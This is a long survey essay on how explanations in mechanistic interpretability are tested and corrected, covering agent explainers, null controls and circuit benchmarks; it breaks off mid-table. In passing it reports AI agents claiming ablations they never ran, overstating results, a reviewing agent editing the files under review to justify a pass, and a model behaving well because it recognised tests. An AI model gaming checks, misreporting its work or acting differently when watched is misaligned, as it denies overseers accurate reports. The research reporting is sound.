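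An agent gets credit on this test for a remembered answer only if the answer fits the model's behaviour. But the test scores only the groups, not their descriptions, so an agent could group all the name movers together and mislabel them as punctuation heads without losing credit. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem interchangeable, even if they do different things. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

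### Circuits whose roles are known

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 circuits containing 163 components with known roles. Each circuit came from a short program compiled into a transformer, which its developers then retrained to make the weights more realistic. Khan and colleagues excluded the indirect-object task because models might remember it.

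The agent HyVE observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three. The table shows how it performed with four language models. The last two rows show human ratings, from 0 to 2, for a sample of 17 components.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
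| Correct role category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis follows from observations | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Planned experiment tests the hypothesis | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The category scores look better than they are because there were only five categories, two for heads and three for MLPs. Always choosing the most common category for each kind of component would be right 64% of the time. The description scores are more informative, and the best is only 0.59.

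Khan and colleagues conclude that the stronger models form reasonable hypotheses but often fail to test them properly. The ratings support this, but the scoring method inflates the gap between hypotheses and experiments, because one person rated the hypotheses, while two people rated the experiments and the lower score counted. The two experiment raters agreed only modestly. A hypothesis that follows from the observations can also still be false.

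One agent planned an incomplete test of a circuit that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP marks each "x", and a later attention head averages the marks by attending equally to every token so far. The agent correctly proposed that this head computes the fraction from the marks. To test this, it planned to mean-ablate the head and measure how the output changed for different fractions.

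If ablating the head disrupted the output, that would show that the head matters, but not how it gets the answer. The head might attend equally to all the tokens or favour those marked "x", and ablation could disrupt the output in either case. The attention weights would distinguish the two. One of HyVE's descriptions of this head wrongly said that it favours "x".

Other tests failed because the code didn't work. Agents mixed up array dimensions, called the supplied functions incorrectly or miscounted positions because of the marker at the start of the text. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half its code runs failed, and it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Stronger models have since replaced all four, so coding errors may now be less of an obstacle.

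When HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation. But the instructions for its final summary state that all components "have been validated and classified". The summary can therefore leave out the doubt about a tentative explanation, much as the word "provisional" lost its force in the vasculitis notes.

Testing improved the explanations. When Khan and colleagues removed HyVE's testing stage, description scores fell by 0.01 to 0.07, and the share of whole tasks it described correctly fell by 1 to 14 percentage points. They also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code ran a causal intervention on only 15 of them. On 12 it relied on observation alone, and on four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified as many whole tasks as HyVE did with the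 same language model, so a score based only on identifying the task would not have shown that experiments were missing.

### A rival hypothesis in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers. Using Claude, the agent first proposed that one head was a main carrier of the third number. Ablating the head didn't reduce accuracy, so the agent rejected this idea and proposed that the head was a backup. It then ablated the head together with two others that carry the same number, and accuracy fell. An agent that stopped after the first ablation could have dismissed the head as irrelevant, a mistake that self-repair makes more likely.

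Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and one for Gemini. Gemini had scored highest for descriptions on the artificial circuits, but in Llama it often treated a component as a cause because its output pointed towards the right answer. The researchers had deliberately included components for which this reasoning is misleading, such as a late MLP whose output points strongly towards the right answer, but whose ablation lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. The researchers inferred the reference roles from their own interventions, so these roles are less certain than those of the compiled circuits.

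### Producing explanations and checking them

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents make it easy to produce plausible, statistically supported accounts. HyVE's fees were $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit for the three commercial models. Human checking is much slower. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had people review 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them by agents, and rerun the code. Each review took 2.2 hours on average. A backlog of unchecked explanations is therefore likely, but nobody has measured how many false explanations researchers accept because of one.

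Some agents made claims that their results or code did not support. An agent replicating the indirect-object study wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the model's, so the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit did less damage than ablating random components (0.73 times as much). The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies when their code showed they had not.

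Agents can also help with checking. Bai and colleagues built one that reruns code and compares the results with the written claims. It found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had found, plus 51 others. The count of extra failures somewhat favours the agent, because it ran three times and a failure in any run counted, while only one person reviewed each project. Its agreement with the human reviewers was above 80%, but only about 45% when it couldn't run the code. It usually took less than half an hour to review research done by agents. In early trials it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

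Such checks can expose a false report, but a correctly reported experiment may still fit several mechanisms. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) therefore examines which evidence language models choose to collect. It builds on a classic puzzle in which people learn that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule, then try to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" learns little from trying 8, 10, 12, because that triple also fits "any rising numbers." Trying 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules.

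Agents may also be less strict with their own ideas than with other people's. In a particle-physics task described in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), four of 15 agents defended a measurement with physics that their own data contradicted. In another case from the same study, an agent rejected a false belief that the researchers had planted, then defended its own choice with three claims that its results refuted.

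Some newer systems search for alternative explanations or check results separately. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them with targeted prompts. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) use a separate agent to check whether a result holds with other methods, data or models. They gave their system the main claims of 16 papers, without the papers or their code, and asked it to design and run the tests. Human experts rated its reliability at 83% to 92% on four aspects of the work, about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's. The researchers still recommend human involvement.

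That trial measured how well the system tests published claims, but not whether it would abandon a false one. HyVE's results show that agents can improve their own explanations by testing and revising hypotheses. None of these interpretability studies measured how often an agent overturns a plausible but false explanation that people have accepted. Researchers could measure this by giving agents such explanations for compiled circuits, whose real mechanisms are known.

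## Why the first explanations were accepted and how they were corrected

The table compares ten explanations from the earlier sections. The time is the difference between the years in which the claim and the test appeared, so it is approximate.

| Claim | Evidence first offered | Test that reopened it | Who ran the test | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A BERT neuron stands for the theme of its top sentences | Top sentences from one dataset | Top sentences from other datasets | Bolukbasi and colleagues, on their own pilot work | Before publication | Overturned |
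| A high description score shows that the network learned the feature | High scores on trained networks, and a control on a small random one | The same scores on larger random networks | Heap and colleagues | 2 years | Narrowed |
| Middle-layer MLPs store facts | Causal tracing and successful edits | Comparing tracing with editing fact by fact | Hase and colleagues | 1 year | Narrowed |
| If patching a direction changes the output as predicted, the network uses that direction | Successful patches | Removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore | Makelov and colleagues | Same year | Disputed |
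| Induction heads cause most in-context learning | Both appear together; ablations in small models | Ablating induction heads but sparing function-vector heads | Yin and Steinhardt | 3 years | Narrowed |
| Induction heads match only the current token with an earlier copy | Attention patterns on repeated tokens | Causal scrubbing | Redwood Research | Same year | Narrowed |
| A circuit of 26 heads picks the indirect object | Path patching and 87% faithfulness | A search for omissions, then other ablations and statistical tests | The original team, then several others | Up to 2 years | Narrowed |
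| Networks do modular addition by adding angles | A close study of one kind of network | Checking whether scores depend on the distance between the numbers | Zhong and colleagues | Same year | Absorbed into a wider account |
| Networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices | Scores that fit a formula; ablations | Examining the inputs of single neurons | Stander and colleagues | 1 year | Absorbed into a wider account |
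| Networks combine permutations by tracking cosets | Neurons constant on cosets; interventions | The same interventions on networks that cannot use cosets | Wu, Jaburi and colleagues | 1 year | Absorbed into a wider account |

Only one of the ten claims failed outright, and the researchers caught the mistake before publishing it. Five still hold in a narrower form, three became part of a wider account, and one is still in dispute. In eight cases, a different team ran the test.

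The list contains only explanations that somebody reopened, so it can't show how many others would fail if reexamined. Identifying causes in hindsight is also unreliable, as Zwaan and colleagues' study of physicians showed.

### Reasoning that stopped early

Graber and colleagues' division between cognitive and system factors also applies here. One cognitive fault is failing to consider a rival explanation. The matrix account of permutation networks rested on four findings, none of which came from comparing matrix multiplication with another way of producing the same scores.

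Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe an older example. In 2017, researchers found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Two years later, another team ablated this "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. The neuron did track sentiment, but this did not show that the network depended on it. The ablation may still have hidden part of the neuron's role, because other parts of a network can compensate for a removed component (self-repair).

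Relying on one dataset is another fault. Besides the BERT neurons, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* mentions a refusal feature that researchers had identified on chat data but that did not carry over to web text. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a sceptical commentary, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed even slightly.

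Coding the labels in only one way can be similarly misleading, because the network may not divide up the inputs as the researcher does. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that no single SAE feature could reliably identify harmful requests. They pointed out that the SAE might have missed the concept, or that the model might have no single concept matching their label. A researcher who considered only one of these possibilities would be accepting an explanation of the negative result too early.

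### Tests and incentives that let errors through

The most common problem in the table is a test that a rival explanation would also pass. Description scores, successful edits and the coset interventions all had this fault. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion.

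The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan covers 60,000 places and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 60 will seem to respond, even in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same weakness, because probes, SAEs and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative.

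Such a fault can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study in which many methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomized the network's weights. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network at all. People notice edges too, so the maps seemed sensible whether or not they reflected the network. By the time of the study, researchers had already applied such maps to medical images.

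Selective display makes weak evidence look stronger. The best dozen features from an SAE are one example, and a flattering scale is another. SAE papers often report how much of a model's performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

recovered loss = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.3 and the loss with zeros is 10, the SAE recovers 7.7 of the 8 points lost by using zeros, or 96%. Replacing the activations with zeros does so much damage that almost any other replacement would get a high score. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate extrapolates from general trends,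 and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right trend for a given model is hard to find.

The claim that the field rewards replication too little is harder to support. Eight of the tests in the table came from other teams, so finding a fault in a known result can clearly earn a publication. A study that only confirmed the result might not be published, and readers then wouldn't know whether anyone had checked it. This is plausible, but none of the ten cases measures it.

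### Which cases were premature closure

An error counts as premature closure only if a reasonable alternative was available and the researchers could have tested it. Researchers' trust in description scores best fits these criteria, because they already knew the alternative from the 2023 comparison with random networks.

The coset account and the claim about stored facts are milder cases. The experiments behind the coset account tested a rival, the matrix account, but did not test whether the interventions would give the same results with a third algorithm. Such a test was possible because networks that do modular addition already existed.

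The premature acceptance of the explanations for induction heads and the indirect-object circuit happened mostly among readers. The original teams had published their doubts, but readers built on the conclusions without taking those doubts into account.

The modular addition case is ordinary scientific refinement, since the clock explanation was sound for the network originally studied. The dispute over patched directions, by contrast, is mostly about what an explanation should cover.

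### Retractions and authors' reversals

All ten corrections appeared in new papers and posts, not as retractions. Formal retractions seem to be rare in this field, judging from well-known cases rather than a count. One reason is that the original measurements have usually held up, as they did for causal tracing, and journals generally retract papers for unreliable data or analysis, not for conclusions that went too far. The disadvantage is that someone who reads only the original paper gets no warning that its explanation was later corrected.

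Researchers sometimes correct their own earlier work in a follow-up. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* updates a post from a few months earlier and describes the results as "now substantially more negative".

The clearest reversal is in Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in an image model that became a standard example of superposition after they published it in *Zoom In* (2020). A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, that this circuit was the only one of its kind they ever saw, and that, to Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published another.

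This is close to premature closure. If the reading was right, something later in the network would recover the car, and the researchers could have looked for it. Six years passed before one of them said publicly that the example was wrong.

Cammarata also concludes, much more broadly, that superposition was the wrong explanation for this image model and that single neurons are mostly understandable in modern networks. When Cammarata retrained the image model with an improved design but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, and did not pack unrelated concepts together. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each direction of activation. Figures like these mean little without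 the same figures for random directions in activation space, because people who studied BERT found patterns in random directions too.

The reversal is in dispute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 open language models must keep active on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. A technical paper by Cammarata's colleagues had reported 7.8% for one model, but it counted only neurons in the parts of the network selected for that token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction in a large model may therefore involve many neurons, even if each has a clear meaning. The study doesn't test whether the neurons have clear meanings, and it has no bearing on the 2020 circuit.

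### Changes of research priority

Laboratories have also moved away from some methods without retracting any findings. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would give SAE research a lower priority. They had trained classifiers to detect harmful requests and tested them on unfamiliar data and new jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards).

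An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of data but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

Marks, who has used SAEs in other research, replied that even a perfect SAE might not have done better in this comparison. A probe that uses only a few clear concepts need not generalize better than one that uses everything, so the result is weak evidence about whether the features are real. Nanda, who had worked on the study, answered that the decision was based on many results, including feature absorption and failures on other tasks.

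One of those results came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that simple methods matched SAEs even where SAEs had looked promising, such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset. Two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, comes closer to admitting an error. The team says it made "significant tactical errors" by judging SAEs on how well they reconstructed activations instead of on what people could do with them. These errors concern how the team chose and measured its research, and the team does not withdraw any claim about a network.

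Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its focus, away from trying to understand networks' mechanisms fully and towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, neither of which is evidence against a particular circuit.

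AI Frontiers nevertheless cites DeepMind's decision as evidence that no finding in the field has held up over time. The table does not support so broad a conclusion, because most of the claims kept a substantial part of their content. The commentary also recommends a rival approach that its author has worked on. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) prefers to judge interpretability claim by claim, but concedes that the field had not yet produced a clear success in AI safety.

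### The dispute over remedies

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute. They show how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps, starting with the claim that neurons tuned to a particular feature are the "foundation" of how networks work. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning. Predicting that such neurons exist is better, but finding them would not show that they matter. Predicting that accuracy will fall when someone ablates them is better still.

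The strongest version of their proposal predicts that, on inputs containing the feature, the fall will be larger for neurons more closely tuned to it. It also considers a rival explanation, that the network relies on directions spread over many neurons. If so, removing those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons. This comparison is the most useful part of the proposal, since a result can favour one explanation only if the other predicts something different.

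In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set numerical thresholds before analyzing a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. The thresholds limited how far the explanation could differ from the network in its outputs and weights. They also required the predicted effects of patching and ablating each component to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.

The explanation narrowly failed the output test, with a difference 1.74 times the limit, and passed the other three. McCann acknowledges that it could hardly have failed those three. McCann had built the explanation from the network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically. The original method of predicting patching effects had done badly, with negative correlations in three of five networks. McCann replaced it with one that is mathematically guaranteed to give almost exactly the measured effect.

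A fixed threshold therefore prevents researchers from lowering the standard afterwards, but they can still choose a test that any explanation would pass. The threshold was more useful when McCann compared separately trained networks. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, and this clear failure led to the hypothesis that the networks hold similar information in rotated coordinates.

Numerical standards may also come too early. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, point out that young sciences often begin with qualitative discoveries. Biologists discovered cells long before cancer researchers counted white blood cells. Researchers who don't yet know what to measure may set a threshold for the wrong quantity. But a qualitative claim can still be falsifiable. For example, to test the car circuit, someone only had to look for a later neuron that read the combination.

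Other researchers publish early so that colleagues can comment and correct. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a new method in *Circuits Updates*, a series in which readers are asked to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The SAE probing results were revised within months, which suggests that early publication can work. But it helps only if somebody runs the test, and the car circuit suggests that often nobody does.

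Google DeepMind proposes judging explanations by "empirical payoffs on tasks". Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without fully explaining the model.

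ROME's successful edits showed that a method's usefulness can be weak evidence for an explanation, even when it is a good reason to keep the method. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat practical use as only one of several virtues, which include being hard to adjust when a result contradicts the explanation. By that standard, allowing approximate cosets in response to the modular addition results would have weakened the coset account. They consider compact proofs a promising way to combine these virtues, though Jaburi had helped develop the proofs for permutation networks.

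The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Google DeepMind accepts a refutable prediction about a model as one kind of task. It also warns that people can do well on a task without solving the real problem, as with a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit admissions. In the Sonnet case, the change in behaviour might have been a side effect of altering the activations rather than evidence of what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it. Ruling out a side effect, which Google DeepMind calls "a core difficulty", requires an experiment in which the two explanations predict different results.

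## How well the checks work when the answer is known

An experiment meant to separate two explanations may fail to do so without anyone noticing. Researchers can check for this by running it on explanations they already know to be true or false. By Bayes' rule, a pass is strong evidence only if false explanations seldom pass. If 90% of true explanations and 5% of false ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that an explanation is true by 18. If 60% of the false ones pass, it multiplies them by only 1.5.

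*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where researchers often simplify a complicated system by tracking only a few of its variables. A standard check is whether those variables predict their own future. The study tried this check on an empty simplification that replaces every state of the system with zero. Zero always follows zero, so the prediction is perfect. The simplification passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem. A second check, on whether the simplification preserves quantities chosen beforehand, rejected it every time.

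The study also tested the checks on correct explanations, because a check that rejected everything would reject every empty explanation too. On 24 artificial systems, the two checks together accepted all 24 correct simplifications and none of the 72 empty ones. The first check alone accepted 47 of the empty ones.

The same problem arises with language models. Linear CKA, a popular measure of how similar two networks' activations are, compares the activations as a whole, so it can't show that a particular direction in one network corresponds to a particular one in the other. Rotating a proposed correspondence at random ruins it but leaves the CKA score unchanged. In Pythia models, a check that relied partly on CKA accepted 12 of 20 false correspondences. A better check altered one model's activations, translated the change into the other model and compared the effects on their outputs. It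 rejected all 20 false correspondences and accepted the true one in all four settings.

### Comparing a result with random networks

For most interpretability methods, the simplest null control is a network with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy. They then apply it to B copies of the network with different random weights and calculate

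p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

With B = 20, a trained network that was no different from the 20 random ones would rank first by luck one time in 21. So if no random network scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05. If one random network does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is not significant.

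Twenty random networks are enough for a single test, but not when a researcher probes 12 layers and reports the best result. The simplest correction divides the p-value limit of 0.05 by 12, which gives about 0.004, and a p-value that small requires at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test with 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random networks. Probes can use the traces of words that random layers pass on, and SAEs seem to do the same.

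In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. This time they kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the layers after them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond what its token vectors contain.

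The choice of random network depends on the claim. Randomizing every weight tests whether the result needs training, while randomizing everything except the token vectors tests whether the later layers contribute anything. Lan and colleagues include null controls in their proposed auditing guidelines, but they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

### Features that pass one check and fail the next

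*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tests the labels of SAE features. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each feature, they found the next token most over-represented when the feature was active and treated it as the feature's concept. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual.

This check rejected all 16 false features it was tried on. Each of the four settings had four kinds: a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a real feature and a feature that was almost never active. That is encouraging, but the result is also consistent with a check that accepts up to about 17% of such features. The noisy copies were also easy to reject because they had lost most of their connection with the concept. Features from an SAE trained on a random network would have been a harder test because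 they do well on description scores.

The researchers then selected the 150 features in each setting with the strongest connection to their concept. On text that they had not used for labelling, they ablated each feature and calculated

score = (rise in loss where the concept comes next − rise in loss elsewhere) ÷ standard error of the difference

A label counted as supported if the score was above 1.96 and the loss on the concept rose. For comparison, other features with similar activity but different concepts were ablated and scored on the first feature's concept.

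Excluding features whose concept was too rare in the new text, and a few without a suitable match, left 405 features. Ablation supported 45% of their labels, compared with 0.5% for the matched features. Features that passed the first check were therefore far more likely than the matched features to have the predicted effect, but more than half of them failed the second check.

Some of these failures may be due to the ablation test. To measure its sensitivity, the researchers ablated directions they had calculated to affect the concept's score directly. In the two Pythia-160M settings, the test detected 90% of them. In the two Pythia-410M settings, ablating these directions often had the wrong relative effect, so a label's failure there is only weak evidence against it.

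In the Pythia-160M settings, ablation supported 40% of the labels. If the test also misses a tenth of features' real effects, the corrected figure is 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 44%. The real share may be higher, because the calculated directions should have unusually clear effects and self-repair can hide the effect of ablating a feature. Across all four settings, strengthening a feature where it was normally inactive supported 65% of the labels, and 70% of the labels passed at least one of the two tests.

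### Circuit-finding methods on a known circuit

Researchers can measure how often a method finds a true explanation by testing it on networks with known circuits, like those on which Khan and colleagues tested their agent. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, makes such networks from short programs. InterpBench, a 2024 collection, contains networks that were trained to follow a known circuit and have more realistic weights than Tracr's.

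For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind to do the indirect-object task. They used it to compare methods that score every connection by importance. They rated each method by the probability that a random connection from the true circuit scores higher than a random one from outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5 on average.

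They also tested the methods on ordinary models, including GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the complete circuit. There they kept the highest-scoring connections and measured

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

They repeated this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and calculated how far faithfulness was from 1 on average.

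| Method | Finding the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast approximation of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Fast approximation of mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Slower, more accurate approximation of patching | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Comparing what one part writes with what the next reads | 0.71 | 0.42 |

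Patching each connection separately did best on GPT-2 but worst on the known circuit, where it tended to rank the true connections below the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. Too few examples would normally push the score towards 0.5, not far below it, so missed joint effects seem the more likely cause. Mean ablation scored well on the known circuit but poorly on GPT-2.

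The two columns come from different networks, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole disagreement. The comparison also includes only one known circuit, and random scores averaged 0.44 over three attempts instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in the known-circuit column mean little. Even so, a researcher who chose a method by its faithfulness on GPT-2 would have picked the one that scored worst on the known circuit.

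Another weakness of the distance measure is that small circuits hardly affect it, although they are the ones people have some hope of understanding. Suppose a method's circuits did nothing when they contained up to 2% of the connections and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards. Its distance would still be only about 0.03, as good as most of the best methods in the table.

*MIB* also tests methods that look for a single variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For this variable in Gemma-2-2B, distributed alignment search (DAS) reached an average interchange accuracy of 77%, compared with 63% for choosing individual neurons and 51% for choosing SAE features. Every method did badly on the digit that people carry when they add two-digit numbers, averaging 29% to 33% in Gemma. Nobody knows for certain which variables these models use, so the methods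 may have failed to find this one or the model may not have it.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Combining several circuit-finding methods improved the results, as did filtering out connections with unstable effects. The largest gains in finding variables came from methods that could look for curved patterns in the activations as well as straight directions. This flexibility makes it easier to find variables that the network represents in complicated ways, but it also raises the risk of finding variables that aren't there.

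### Explanations that fit a network without a mechanism

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any algorithm for a task will fit any network that does the task, if the algorithm's variables can correspond to patterns of any shape in the activations instead of only the straight directions that DAS uses. The proof relies on a few assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output has an activation that can produce it.

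Under those assumptions, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's output, and insert an activation that makes the network produce that output. The patch then succeeds because the map computed the output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They hypothesized that the model records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, a linear map came close to 100% only after full training.

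The test sentences were new, but they shared names with the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, test accuracy was low. DAS's defenders had asked for high accuracy on examples not used in training. These results show that those examples must also differ from the training examples in whatever the map could have memorized. *MIB* partly guards against such memorization, because its private test set for the indirect-object task contains new names and objects.

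Limiting the map to linear directions also helps, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principle for deciding how flexible a map should be. Even linear maps sometimes gave a higher interchange accuracy than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can supply part of the answer.

Many explanations can pass even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. They also searched the network for places that matched either of two possible algorithms, and found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy.

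None of the networks in the study had exactly one circuit explanation. The median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell when a network was trained on several tasks at once, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it significantly.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem, since many of the circuits may differ only in connections that hardly matter. The networks also had much more capacity than such a simple task requires. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who believes so should show why.

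### Two pathways to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a smaller example to show what can narrow down the explanations. A network has one input, 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either part is 1. Three circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together) reproduce the network's normal behaviour when everything outside them is set to 0.

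Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because it leaves A alone and B alone, which are equally small and both incomplete. Forcing one part to 1 when the input is 0 does separate them:

| Experiment | Network's output | A alone predicts | B alone predicts | Both together predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
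| Input 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts predicts every result, and no amount of repeating the first two experiments would have shown this. New kinds of intervention can rule out explanations that had fit perfectly and can't add any, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between those that remain.

### How many experiments a claim needs

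Even a well-chosen intervention gives unreliable results if researchers try it on too few prompts. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are enough. (These are not the He and Wu who studied permutation networks.) One of their main examples is the claim that some set of at most k attention heads carries the answer to a task. They replace the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a second prompt that has a different answer, and count a success if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer. The claim is true if, for some set of k or fewer heads, this succeeds on more than, say, 90% of prompts.

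They consider procedures that wrongly confirm a false claim with a probability of at most α. If the claim is true, any such procedure that is sure to confirm it eventually needs an average of at least

log(1/α) ÷ D\*

experiments. D\* measures how much one experiment contributes, on average, to distinguishing the real network from the most similar network in which the claim is false. If D\* is zero, no number of experiments is enough. This is the situation of someone who studies the two-pathway network without forcing either part.

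For a set of heads with success rate μ and a threshold τ,

D\* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With natural logarithms, a threshold of 90% and α = 0.05, the minimum depends heavily on how far the set is above the threshold:

| True success rate | Minimum average number of prompts |
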